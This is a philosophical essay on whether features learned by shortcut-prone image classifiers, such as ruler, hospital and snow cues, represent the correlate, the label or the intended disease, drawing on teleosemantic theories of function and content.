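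Images that contradict the shortcut can also fail to correct a classifier because it memorises them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which the intended cue always matched the label. The shortcut matched it 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large. Each example also had 298 random numbers attached. The intended cue alone was enough for a perfect score, and the roughly 100 examples where the shortcut was wrong were evidence for using that cue.

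The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but it was less than 40% accurate on new data in which the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and fitted the exceptions by their random numbers, which didn't help with new examples. Puli and colleagues trace this to the standard loss, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. This steers training towards rules that separate the classes widely with small weights, and a cue with large values needs only a small weight to do this. In their tests, loss functions that discourage extra confidence beyond a certain point reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

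That is probably only part of the cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, a cue shared by most of the training images can keep its greater influence even when the loss limits confidence in this way.

A correlate doesn't have to be common for a network to learn it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one category, then to test images from all categories. For some patterns, altering one to three of at least 50,000 training images was enough that adding the pattern noticeably raised the network's estimate for that category in many test images. The pattern never appeared in any other category during training, so the network saw no counterexamples to the correlation.

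## Does training history make the ruler or the cancer the thing detected?

On a selected-effect account, the function of a feature that responds to rulers is whatever it did that explains why training kept it. Training strengthened the feature because rulers tended to accompany the label "malignant", and people assigned that label after looking at lesions or biopsies. The explanation therefore involves rulers, labels and cancer, which leaves more than one candidate for what the feature is for detecting. Training also may not be the kind of history that can give anything a function.

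### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

In natural selection, organisms vary, and traits that help them leave more offspring become common. Gradient descent instead lowers the loss by making many small changes to the weights of a single network, without any reproduction or elimination of rivals.

The philosopher Justin Garson argues in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016) that a trait can get its function through differential retention, without reproducing. Its function can come from an activity that helped it last while others did not. This would cover connections in the brain, some of which persist while others disappear.

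Garson (2024) adds that the retention must happen within a population, which *Functions and Populations* takes to be a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but few people would say that hardness has the function of resisting the waves. One rock's survival presumably makes little difference to the next rock's. The features of a network come closer to being a population, because they all reduce the same errors. Once one feature predicts the labels well, less error is left for the others to correct, as happened with the lesion cue after the ruler had gained its full weight.

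*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that training, though it works on a single network, retains some of the weight patterns within it. A large network starts with many random patterns, and gradient descent amplifies those that reduce error and diminishes the rest. The wolf detector fits this description best, because its training only had to give some of Inception's existing features large weights and others small ones. The description is harder to apply to a skin classifier whose features change throughout training, because the finished ruler feature may not resemble anything present at the start.

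Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a similar comparison for language models. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss during training. They grant that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but they think the difference is irrelevant because evolution and gradient descent both supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

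A more serious difference than randomness is that gradient descent seems closer to building than to selecting. Natural selection explains hearts by what earlier hearts did, whereas gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and then changes the weight. Similarly, a carpenter who planes a door until it fits has not selected it from a population of doors. If functions require selection among alternatives, then the ruler feature has no function of this kind, and it is no more for detecting rulers than for detecting cancer.

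This objection shows that training is a poor match for Darwinian selection. But a selected-effect function requires only that a thing's effects explain why it is there, and training can meet that condition. Each change to the weights depends on how the feature affected the output on actual images and their labels. If the feature's activity had not correlated with the labels, training would have weakened it.

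Some philosophers base functions directly on learning, without needing to call it selection. Fred Dretske proposed that conditioning can recruit an internal state because of what the state indicates, and that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback as one of three processes that can stabilise a system's behaviour, along with natural selection and contributions to the system's own survival. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's idea to language model training, where an algorithm updates the weights that led to a wrong guess about the next word. An image classifier gets feedback in the same sense whenever its output differs from the label.

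Any theory that bases functions on history implies, oddly, that an exact copy without that history has no functions. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, who comes into existence by accident as an exact double of a person and so has no past. Similarly, if a string of random numbers happened to match the weights of Moleanalyzer-pro, it would classify the same moles as melanomas when somebody added a scale bar, but on such a theory its features would have no functions and could not misrepresent anything. Some philosophers avoid this result by tying functions to what would help a thing now. The classifiers in these cases all have histories, so the question for them is which part of that history determines their features' functions.

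### Selection of and selection for

Developers do select in the ordinary sense at one stage. They often train several versions of a network, keep the one that scores best on held-out images and copy it. They copy all its features, including any that did not help it score best.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to describe this difference. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes in them, the lower layer having smaller holes. The small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow, so when a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls, since they got through, but selection for smallness only, because they got through due to their size. A large red ball would have stayed at the top,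 and a small blue one would have fallen to the bottom.

The same test applies to the ruler feature. If rulers had been equally common beside lesions labelled malignant and benign, training would not have strengthened the feature, so responding to rulers was not enough for it to be selected. If a batch of harmless moles photographed beside rulers had been mislabelled as malignant, the feature would still have gained weight from them. If the batch had been cancers mislabelled as benign, the feature would have lost weight. Training therefore selected for agreement with the labels, not for the response to rulers or the correlation with cancer, which both resemble the colour of the balls.

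That result is correct, but it would be the same for every learned feature in every classifier. Artiga reports that the philosophers Goode and Griffiths make a similar complaint about animals. If flies had not contributed to frogs' fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch them, and the same is true of anything else an animal detects. By this reasoning, every signal in nature would mean "fitness-enhancing thing".

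Goode and Griffiths reply that we don't have to choose between such descriptions. A polar bear's coat enhanced fitness by being warm, so "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" describe one success at two levels, like "red" and "coloured". Artiga disagrees, because nothing can be red without being coloured, whereas a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness. Likewise, a ruler can lie beside a mole labelled benign, so "ruler" and "labelled malignant" are different properties that happened to occur together.

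Artiga still concludes that philosophers misapply Sober's test when they use it to settle what an animal's signal represents. Sober asks whether a given ball would have fallen through a given toy. Philosophers arguing about frogs ask what other detector would have evolved if flies had looked like red triangles, which is a question about different frogs. For a classifier, Sober's test identifies what training rewarded, but the feature might still represent something more specific.

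### The frog's signal

The standard example in this debate is a frog that shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) breaks the frog's success into steps. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system produces a signal that varies with the speck's position and speed, and the signal makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue hits the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, which nourishes the frog and helps it survive and breed.

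All of these steps help to explain why frogs have the signal, so it could mean "small dark moving thing", "fly" or "food". Jerry Fodor turned this into an objection to teleosemantics. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) restates his point that if all flies in the frog's surroundings are small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things there are flies, then detecting one looks biologically identical to detecting the other. But a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has made a mistake if its signal means "fly" and no mistake if it means "small dark moving thing". If the signal's meaning depends on how we choose to describe its function, that meaning isn't a fact about the frog.

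*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) adopts Neander's ordering of the candidate contents. The frog tracks specks in order to track flies, and flies in order to get food. "Low" contents, such as the speck, are close to what triggers the signal, and "high" contents, such as food, are close to the reason the signal helped the frog. For the skin classifier, the ruler is low and the malignant label is high, but it is less clear where cancer belongs.

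### Images where the ruler and the label disagreed

Plenty of the small dark moving things around real frogs are not flies, so Fodor's pretence that they all are is false. A similar assumption is true of the 20 wolf photographs, where snow and wolves always appeared together and no husky in snow weakened the classifier's response to snow. The record of rewards therefore fits "the classifier learned to detect snow" and "the classifier learned to detect wolves" equally well.

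The skin and X-ray classifiers had a more informative training history. Whenever a ruler lay beside a mole labelled benign, a feature that pushed the output towards "malignant" increased the loss, and training weakened it a little. This must have happened often with the ISIC images, where rulers are only slightly more common beside malignant lesions than benign ones. At Mount Sinai, about two-thirds of the X-rays had no pneumonia label. A feature that raised the pneumonia score of every Mount Sinai image would have increased the loss on most of them, and training could have kept it only because pneumonia labels were much rarer at the NIH.

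Because of these penalties, the two descriptions no longer fit the training history equally well, so Fodor's objection fails in its original form. The feature gained weight from images that had both a ruler and a malignant label. Training did not reward it for responding to rulers regardless of the label, or for responding to cancer regardless of rulers, since the feature is inactive when a cancer is photographed without one.

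But the penalties do not show whether the feature's content is high or low. If the feature represents malignancy, the penalties can be seen as the result of its mistakes, like the frog's wasted effort when it catches a pellet. Someone who thinks it represents rulers can say that it detected them correctly every time, although doing so was sometimes unhelpful. To decide between these views, we need a theory of which part of the explanation determines the content.

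### What the feature responds to

In Karen Neander's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a perceptual system can be selected for responding to something by going into a certain state, and the state then represents that cause. The frog's signal represents small, dark, moving things because its eyes are sensitive to them. It does not represent nutritional value, because selection cannot have favoured the eyes for responding to something they are not sensitive to.

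This favours the correlate in all three cases. The ruler feature responds the same way whether the lesion beside the ruler is malignant or harmless, so it represents rulers. It may represent something narrower, such as ticks with a certain spacing, since the Heidelberg team's six scale bars had such different effects. A feature that identifies the hospital represents the traces left by a scanner or file processing, and the wolf detector's feature represents a pale area at the bottom of the picture.

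Neander's theory is harder to apply to rulers than this suggests, because it has to explain why the frog's signal represents a speck rather than the light it reflects into the eye. Neander answers that the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the speck. On her theory, when a system was selected for responding to a near cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the signal represents the distant cause.

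Cancer can be a distant cause of the ruler feature's activity. The cancer makes a lesion look suspicious, a doctor lays a ruler beside it, and the ruler appears in the photograph. One could argue that training kept the response to rulers as a way of responding to cancers. The argument is stronger for chest drains and collapsed lungs. It fails for snow, because wolves don't cause snow. It mostly fails for the hospital too, since pneumonia doesn't change how a hospital processes its files, although it can make a patient ill enough to need a portable scanner.

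However, doctors also put rulers beside harmless moles that worry them. Both kinds of lesion worried a doctor, so "lesion that worried a doctor" is a better candidate for the distant content than "cancer". Bergman also notes that several philosophers think Neander's solution fails even for simple animals. On balance, Neander's theory favours the ruler, but less firmly than it favours the snow.

Dretske's theory also starts from the input. It holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his strict definition, a state indicates something only if, under the right background conditions, the probability of that thing given the state is one. A ruler feature could meet this standard for rulers but not for cancer, because some benign moles have rulers beside them. Similarly, a hospital feature could meet it for the hospital but not for pneumonia. In the 20 wolf photographs,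 the snow feature met the standard for both snow and wolves, so the definition does not distinguish between them.

Dretske illustrated a further difficulty with some ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths, much as a scale bar can lead a classifier to call a mole malignant. The bacteria's magnets are then misrepresenting if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but working correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

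He proposed that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing can have a definite representation of that thing. The ruler feature has only one way of detecting anything. The classifier's final output is a better candidate, because during training it can come to depend on rulers, ink and the lesion's border. But training adds any cue that predicts the label, so the label is what these cues have in common. Philosophers also dispute whether the ability to learn solves the problem.

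### Who uses the signal?

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on what its consumer needs. In the frog, the consumer is the tongue mechanism, whose function is to provide food. In the past, it succeeded in the usual way only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "food", even though nothing in the eye can detect nourishment. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines its meaning.

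The philosopher Paul Pietroski tried to show that Millikan's theory gives absurd results. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them see red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red causes in these kimu means "no snorf here", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red". Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property a state represents from the property that causes it.

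A skin classifier that labels a mole malignant because there is a ruler in the photo resembles a kimu walking towards a red flag. Kimus are imaginary creatures from a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, and their attraction to red was selected because it led them uphill at dawn, away from predators. On Millikan's theory, the ruler feature can represent cancer even though only rulers trigger it, provided that the part of the classifier that uses the feature depended on the presence of cancer for its success in training.

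If the consumer of a medical classifier's output is a doctor, the consumer's success depends on whether the patient has the disease. A doctor who removes a lesion because of the output succeeds if the lesion is cancerous, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia succeeds if the patient has a pneumonia that antibiotics can treat. The wolf detector had no comparable user, since nobody was meant to rely on it.

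Doctors are an awkward choice of consumer, however, because Millikan requires that natural selection or learning has shaped a signal's producer and consumer to work together. Training set the ruler feature's weight before any doctor saw the finished classifier's outputs, and doctors act on the final output, not on the feature. A company might later keep a version of its classifier because doctors who used it found more cancers. The doctors' success would then help to explain why the feature still exists, and the case that it detects cancer would be much stronger. Showing this would require evidence about how the company chose its versions.

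The rest of the network, in particular the output layer, acts on the ruler feature. The output layer turns the activity of the features into a probability. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carrying useful information in a usable format from being used, which requires an effect on later processing. The output layer uses the features in this sense, and training adjusted the layer and the features together.

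The output layer succeeds when it gives a probability close to the label. If a harmless mole is labelled "malignant", a high output lowers the loss as much as it would for a real cancer. So if the output layer is the consumer, the ruler feature represents "labelled malignant" on Millikan's theory. David Papineau's version of teleosemantics supports the same conclusion. Bergman explains that it considers only what a consumer does without the help of other systems, and an output layer doesn't treat anyone by itself.

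How far this content differs from the intended target depends on the labels. It hardly differs for lesions with a biopsy, and every label in the wolf photographs was right. It differs more at Mount Sinai, where a mention of possible pneumonia was enough for a positive label. A feature that recognised Mount Sinai's images would represent something like "the report mentions pneumonia".

Critics also complain that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Frogs benefited only from flies that were not infected, so the frog's signal should apparently mean "uninfected fly". The same problem arises for classifiers. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently barely change its weights, so training strengthens a feature mostly through images that the other features got wrong. The ruler feature would then, implausibly, represent "labelled malignant, and not already recognised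 from the lesion". Millikan replies that a signal can represent only conditions about which its producer receives information. This reply works better for the frog than for the classifier, because a ruler does carry some information about the more specific condition.

### Explaining success at a task

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a theory that doesn't require dividing a system into producers and consumers, so it suits a network in which each layer passes its results to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shea looks for systems that produce an outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and for a process, such as learning, that stabilised this outcome. The system's internal states must also have relations to the world that it can exploit, such as correlations. A state's content comes from the correlation that explains how the system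 succeeds at its task.

A trained classifier seems to qualify. It correctly labels many different images, feedback stabilised this behaviour, and its features correlate with things in the images. The ruler feature correlates almost perfectly with rulers and less well with malignant labels, but its correlation with the labels explains the classifier's success more directly. The feature raised the score, which was right when the label was "malignant". The presence of a ruler explains the success only if we add that rulers tended to accompany malignant labels. The same reasoning favours the label "wolf" over snow and the label "pneumonia" over the hospital, at least when the feature does nothing except raise the score.

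The verdict could change if the network used the feature differently. GraphDerm finds rulers so that it can estimate a lesion's size. That step succeeds only if there is a ruler, so its ruler detector represents rulers. Similarly, to read lungs correctly, an X-ray network might have to detect which images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department and allow for their inverted colours. A feature that it used to allow for the inversion would represent the inversion, even if it also happened to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not establish whether their pneumonia network did anything like this.

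On Shea's theory, therefore, a feature that responds to a correlate usually represents the label, but this depends on what the network does with the feature. The theory assigns content in a similar way to Millikan's, so it may share the problem of contents that are too specific.

### Can a feature represent several things at once?

In Bergman's view, the frog's signal has several contents at once. Philosophers do not even agree on what a correct theory should say about the frog, and Bergman argues that the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. "Speck", "fly" and "food" each describe a real respect in which today's signal can match the occasions when such signals helped the frog's ancestors, so the signal can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

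Some candidates can still be ruled out, such as pellets, because catching them never helped a frog. Bergman first compared the situation to a vague word such as "bald", which is unclear for some heads but plainly wrong for a full head of hair. In the later paper, Bergman decided that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still argued that a signal can be subject to several standards at once.

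On this account, the skin classifier's ruler feature represents both rulers and lesions labelled malignant, and perhaps cancers as well. A correctly labelled cancer beside a ruler meets every standard, but a correctly labelled harmless mole beside a ruler meets only the lowest, which is that a ruler is present. For the X-ray network, the candidates for what is represented are traces of the hospital, a positive label and pneumonia. For the wolf detector, they are a pale background, the label "wolf" and a wolf. A wristwatch is not a candidate for any of the three, because watches played no part in their training.

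Goode and Griffiths had made a similar suggestion, that "fly" suits ecology and "moving black dot" suits the study of the nervous system. Artiga objects that this makes the content depend on the observer's interests. Bergman's proposal avoids the objection because all of the standards come from the history itself.

Bergman's argument from disagreement seems weaker for the ruler, since most people who hear the story are sure that the classifier should have detected cancer. But they know what the classifier's designers wanted, whereas the frog had no designer. If they had only the images, the labels and the changes to the weights, they would find it much harder to be sure. Bergman's proposal is the most convincing of these as an account of what training history alone can settle. An engineer also loses little by accepting it, because each condition can be stated and tested separately.

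### Cancer does not feed the network

"Cancer" still has a weaker claim to be on the list than "food" does for the frog. Frogs still have the detector because flies nourish them, and no labelling could change that or make a pellet nourishing. Detecting a cancer does nothing for a network. If someone reversed every label in a skin collection, training would turn the ruler into equally strong evidence for "benign", and the loss would fall just as far.

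Food and cancer also come at different points in the chain of causes. Food results from the frog's snap, and the frog's success depends on it. Cancer comes before the photograph and is one of the reasons a doctor used a ruler and a pathologist wrote "malignant". Once the image and its label exist, the network's success no longer depends on whether the patient had cancer.

The frog and the classifier differ even more after training. A frog that keeps swallowing pellets goes hungry, but a classifier with fixed weights stays the same however many moles it misclassifies. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, reserves the fullest kind of representation for states whose failures register within the system's own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgement. The loss could register failures in this way during training, but when the classifier is used in a clinic,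 any harm from a mistake falls on the patient.

Cancer helped shape the ruler feature only to the extent that the people who wrote the labels were responding to cancer. When a biopsy determines the label "malignant", the label is closely tied to the disease. Pneumonia labels are tied much more loosely to the disease if software counts every mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case, so there is less reason to say that a feature trained on them is for detecting pneumonia.

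## Do the designers' intentions make disease detection the function?

A smoke alarm with a broken sensor is still for detecting smoke, because somebody designed it to do that. It has no ancestors whose success explains why it exists, and it may never have detected smoke itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when we talk about an artefact's function, we may mean what its designer or user intended it to do.

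By this standard, a melanoma classifier is for detecting melanoma. Its makers collect images of melanomas and moles, attach doctors' diagnoses to them, and sell the result to people who want to find melanomas, not rulers. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the example of SkinVision, a melanoma app. Repeated failure doesn't change the function either. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is still a smoke alarm, though a bad one.

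Philosophers can't explain what thoughts are about by appealing to intentions, because intentions are themselves about something and the explanation would be circular. Explaining a classifier's function by its designers' intentions isn't circular, since the designers had those intentions before they built it. But the function is then borrowed from the designers, much as ink on a page gets its meaning from the people who write and read it.

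### Does the purpose reach a feature that nobody planned?

In one common type of smoke alarm, a lamp shines into a small chamber, and any smoke scatters light onto a sensor. The designer meant the sensor to respond to scattered light and meant that response to indicate smoke. No designer is known to have planned a ruler feature like this. If a feature's function required an intention about that particular feature, the ruler feature would have no function. Neither would a feature that responds to a mole's ragged border, because nobody planned that one either.

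That seems too strict, since an intention can cover things the person doesn't know about. Someone who leaves "all my books" to a friend also leaves the ones they had forgotten. Similarly, developers who start a training run presumably want whatever features it produces to help detect melanoma. But they would probably have removed the ruler feature if they had known about it, so it seems more like a library book that happened to be on the shelf, which the person didn't mean to leave to the friend.

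Ruth Millikan suggests that something new can also derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. If the designers set up the training to produce a melanoma detector, all the features it produced would be for detecting melanoma, even those the designers would not have approved of. But it is hard to decide what counts as the mechanism. The same training algorithm is used for moles, X-rays and wolves, and each time it lowers the loss. Only the whole project, including the choice of images and labels, is aimed at melanoma.

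Even the whole project may be the work of more than one team. Zech and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs of chihuahuas, stoves, speedboats and other things. A feature in their pneumonia network could therefore have formed while another team was training the original network to recognise speedboats.

Both routes also give every feature in a classifier the same function. They imply that the ruler feature and the ragged-border feature are both there to help find melanomas. That may be true, but it doesn't specify what either feature detects.

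### A classifier that was meant to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues built their wolf classifier to be faulty, so their intention favours snow detection as its function and distinguishes it from wolf detection, which the training history could not do. This is the only one of the three cases in which the makers wanted the network to rely on the correlate, so their intention covers the learned feature as well as the device.

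But they also named the two outputs "wolf" and "husky", and they needed the students to believe the classifier was a genuine attempt to tell the animals apart. The classifier's function was therefore to be mistaken for a wolf detector, even though the feature inside it had the function of responding to snow.

On the intention view, an identical network whose makers hoped to detect wolves would have a different function. This isn't a serious objection for devices, since one stone can be a paperweight and an identical one a doorstop. The view is more troubling as an account of what a feature detects, because the two networks would respond identically to every possible photograph.

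Some of the pneumonia networks resemble the wolf classifier more than a medical product. For four of their five artificial groups of patients, Zech and colleagues deliberately made the hospital a good predictor of pneumonia, to find out whether a network would exploit it. They did not need those networks to rely on the hospital or to be good at diagnosis, so it is hard to say what they intended any feature of those networks to detect.

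### What did the developers want, exactly?

Developers usually know which output they want for a given image, but not how the network should arrive at it. Bell and Wang (2026) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that developers have a loose idea of a "true function" that turns each input into the right output. Defining that function precisely is practically impossible, and infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training images. Developers therefore add informal wishes, such as that the network should rely only on certain features.

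Using a ruler was allowed whenever it gave the right label if the developers only wanted each image labeled correctly, but not if they wanted the classifier to reach the label by examining the lesion. The Stanford team probably wanted something like the latter, since they used saliency maps to check that their network was responding to lesions.

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 4% relied on causation, which is how statisticians define the term. The other explanations fell into four groups, and some papers gave more than one. This table shows how common each group was and how it applies to a pneumonia network that uses a portable scanner as a sign of a sicker patient.

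| What a good correlation must do | Share of papers | Would it allow the portable scanner? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on new data | 44% | Yes, if hospitals generally use portable scanners for patients too ill to move |
| Be relevant to the task | 36% | Yes if the task is to estimate the chance of pneumonia, no if it is to read the lungs |
| Avoid harm | 28% | It depends on who uses the output and what they already know |
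| Be one that a person would use | 18% | Probably, since doctors consider how ill the patient is |

The standards give different answers, and some don't give a definite one even on their own. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can hold on all possible data, so somebody has to decide which new data matter. Requiring a classifier to see as humans do also conflicts with the common aim of outperforming doctors. Relevance can even depend on an arbitrary list of categories. One ImageNet photograph in the "tench" category shows a person posing with a fish they caught. The person counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has categories for tench and scuba divers but none for anglers.

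It is unclear whether Zech and colleagues intended to rule out the portable scanner as a cue. They measured how well their networks detected "radiographic findings consistent with pneumonia", which suggests that they wanted a reading of the lungs. They also warned that networks could exploit portable scanners, but that warning appears in the discussion of their results, and they describe no training step meant to reduce the networks' reliance on this cue. They would probably have excluded it if somebody had asked them beforehand, but a hypothetical intention is a weak basis for assigning a function.

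Although the designers' intentions are indefinite, they clearly exclude some shortcuts. No reasonable reading of a melanoma classifier's purpose includes calling every mole a melanoma because there is a scale bar in the image. The portable scanner is a borderline case because the severity of a patient's illness is relevant to whether they have pneumonia.

### When the patient's circumstances are fair evidence

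A network that detects hip fractures can gain a lot from such circumstances. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They also trained networks to predict five facts about the patient, such as age and any recent fall, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The networks predicted all 19 from the image better than chance.

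The researchers then chose test patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures, so that the background facts could no longer help to identify the fractures. Matching for age and sex hardly changed the fracture network's AUC, which was 0.76. Matching for all the patient facts reduced it to 0.67, and adding the hospital facts reduced it to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The last test had only 411 images, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network can have had little ability to detect the fractures themselves. The task was possible, since a different team's fracture network kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, though that team had fewer background facts to match.

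But the background facts are good evidence of a fracture. A doctor who suspects one may well mark the order as a priority, and hospital facts available when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image network did. If a hospital wanted a program to decide, without a doctor, which X-rays a radiologist should read first, a network that detected the urgency of the order might be useful.

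The network's output can mislead a user who already has the same evidence. Suppose that 20% of patients who get a chest X-ray have pneumonia, but 50% of the bedridden ones do. A doctor who knows that a patient is bedridden estimates a 50% chance. The network detects the portable scanner and nothing else relevant, so it also outputs 50%. If the doctor treats this output as independent evidence that raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, the doctor will multiply their own odds by four and arrive at 80%. The true chance is still 50%, because both estimates rest on the same fact.

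Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor of this kind with a formula that combined the network's estimate with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The simulated doctor's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image features and patient facts together and 0.79 for the patient facts alone. So counting evidence twice made the simulated doctor slightly worse, but it still did better with the network than without it. Double counting could do more harm in practice than these AUCs show, because it can turn a 50% chance into 80% without changing the AUC.

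Whether the scanner is fair evidence therefore depends on how the hospital divides the work between the network and the doctor. A designer who intends "pneumonia detection" has not yet decided this. The ruler is a similar case if a doctor put it there because the lesion looked suspicious. A dermatologist who consults the classifier wants a second opinion, but a classifier that relies on the ruler partly repeats the dermatologist's judgment.

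### From the disease to the loss

The training algorithm receives only images and labels, not the designers' intentions, however clear those are. For the Mount Sinai X-rays, several steps separated the labels from the disease.

Zech and colleagues note that a finding on an X-ray is necessary but not sufficient for a diagnosis of pneumonia, because the patient must also have suggestive symptoms. Even a perfect reading of the image could therefore be wrong about the disease. The radiologist's job is to write a useful report, which may mention pneumonia as a possibility when it is far from certain, and radiologists have different thresholds for doing so. They also read X-rays in light of the patient's history, so a mention of pneumonia may reflect a fever as well as a cloudy patch in the lung.

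Next, software turned the report into a label. The researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and fitted a logistic regression to predict those labels from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The regression then labelled the remaining reports. Success at this step meant agreeing with the hand labels, so the regression could have learned shortcuts of its own, such as a phrase that tends to accompany pneumonia. Hernias were too rare for this method, so the researchers counted any report containing the word "hernia" as positive, even if it said "no hernia".

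Finally, the loss rewarded agreement with that label, whether or not the patient with the cloudy patch turned out to have pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues trained their main networks to predict nine diagnoses at once, so the loss also measured agreement with labels other than pneumonia. They were interested only in pneumonia but expected the other eight diagnoses to improve the training. Seven of those eight were more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 46.1% of Mount Sinai's images and 11.9% of the NIH's, and enlarged hearts in 33.7% and 2.5%. A feature that identified the hospital would have helped to predict all seven. Training may have strengthened that feature as much because it helped to predict fluid and enlarged hearts as because it helped to predict pneumonia, and the designers' interest in pneumonia did not affect this.

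Designers can make an intention affect training by changing the data. When Zech and colleagues built their five artificial groups, they made pneumonia equally common in men and women, so the patient's sex alone could not help a network predict the disease. They made pneumonia equally common across hospitals in only one of the groups. Nothing in the original pooled data reflected a wish that the network ignore the hospital, so the network would have learned the same rule from that data whether or not its designers had that wish.

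### Stop signs and giraffes

Facts outside a network might still determine what its states are about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever base their argument for this on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the person's head. Hilary Putnam, one of the view's founders, could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" the word still referred to elms because other people who used it could tell the difference.

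If externalism applies to AI, a classifier's output could be about melanoma because of how people made and trained the system, even if the classifier is poor at telling melanomas from moles. Cappelen and Dever consider systems trained on examples that people labelled by hand. The output of such a system could be about the property the labelled examples actually share, or about the property the labeller had in mind.

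These two options give different results for the wolf classifier. The shared property could be either the wolf or the snow, while the other option favours wolves because whoever labelled the photographs had the animal in mind. The experimenters' plan favours snow, because they meant the classifier to respond to snow even though they meant the label to name an animal. "The designers' intention" can therefore refer to what the labels were meant to name or to what the network was meant to do.

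One of the book's examples is a stop-sign detector that signals with a light. Its programmer declares that the light now means giraffes. If a declaration were enough, the light would then be about giraffes, even though the network had not changed and the light still came on for stop signs. It is more natural to think that the light's meaning depends more on its connection with stop signs, which goes back to how the network was made, than on the programmer's announcement. That supports externalism about training, but it weakens the idea that designers can settle a network's content simply by intending it.

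People could agree to use the light as a signal for giraffes, but that agreement concerns what they do with the output. Whichever features inside the network respond to red paint or straight edges would still affect the light as before. Similarly, writing "melanoma" beside a classifier's output shows a doctor how to read it but doesn't settle what the ruler feature contributes. Cappelen and Dever's account of labels doesn't settle this either, because they set aside internal states that are not outputs.

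An externalist could extend the argument to the classifier's internal features, since the labels shaped those too. But this version relies on the training history, and the designers' intention matters only as the reason somebody wrote those labels.

### The classifier's job and the feature's job

A simple compromise is to say that the classifier's function is to detect melanoma, because its makers intended that, while the function of its ruler feature is to detect rulers, because it responds to them. Similarly, a smoke alarm detects smoke, while the sensor inside it detects scattered light.

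The objection is that a part can respond to something without that response being its function. A heart responds to adrenaline, but we can't infer from that alone what the heart is for. On the theory associated with the philosopher Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. A smoke alarm's sensor contributes by setting off the siren when smoke scatters the light, and the same sensor lying in a drawer contributes nothing. By that reasoning, "detecting rulers" is an incomplete description of what the ruler feature does, because the feature also raises the melanoma score.

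This keeps the compromise but improves it. A part's contribution can differ from the job of the whole, and the sensor does not detect smoke on its own. The function of the ruler feature would then be to raise the melanoma score when a picture contains a ruler, a description that includes both the correlate and the disease.

What a feature contributes depends on where someone uses the classifier. A feature that identifies the hospital helps a network rank images pooled from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but not images from Mount Sinai alone.

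A feature's function also depends on which activity we are analysing. A skin classifier matches labels, finds melanomas and misclassifies moles, and the ruler feature contributes strongly to the misclassification. The designers' intentions give us a reason to analyse how a medical device finds disease, and the facts about the network then determine what each feature contributes to that.

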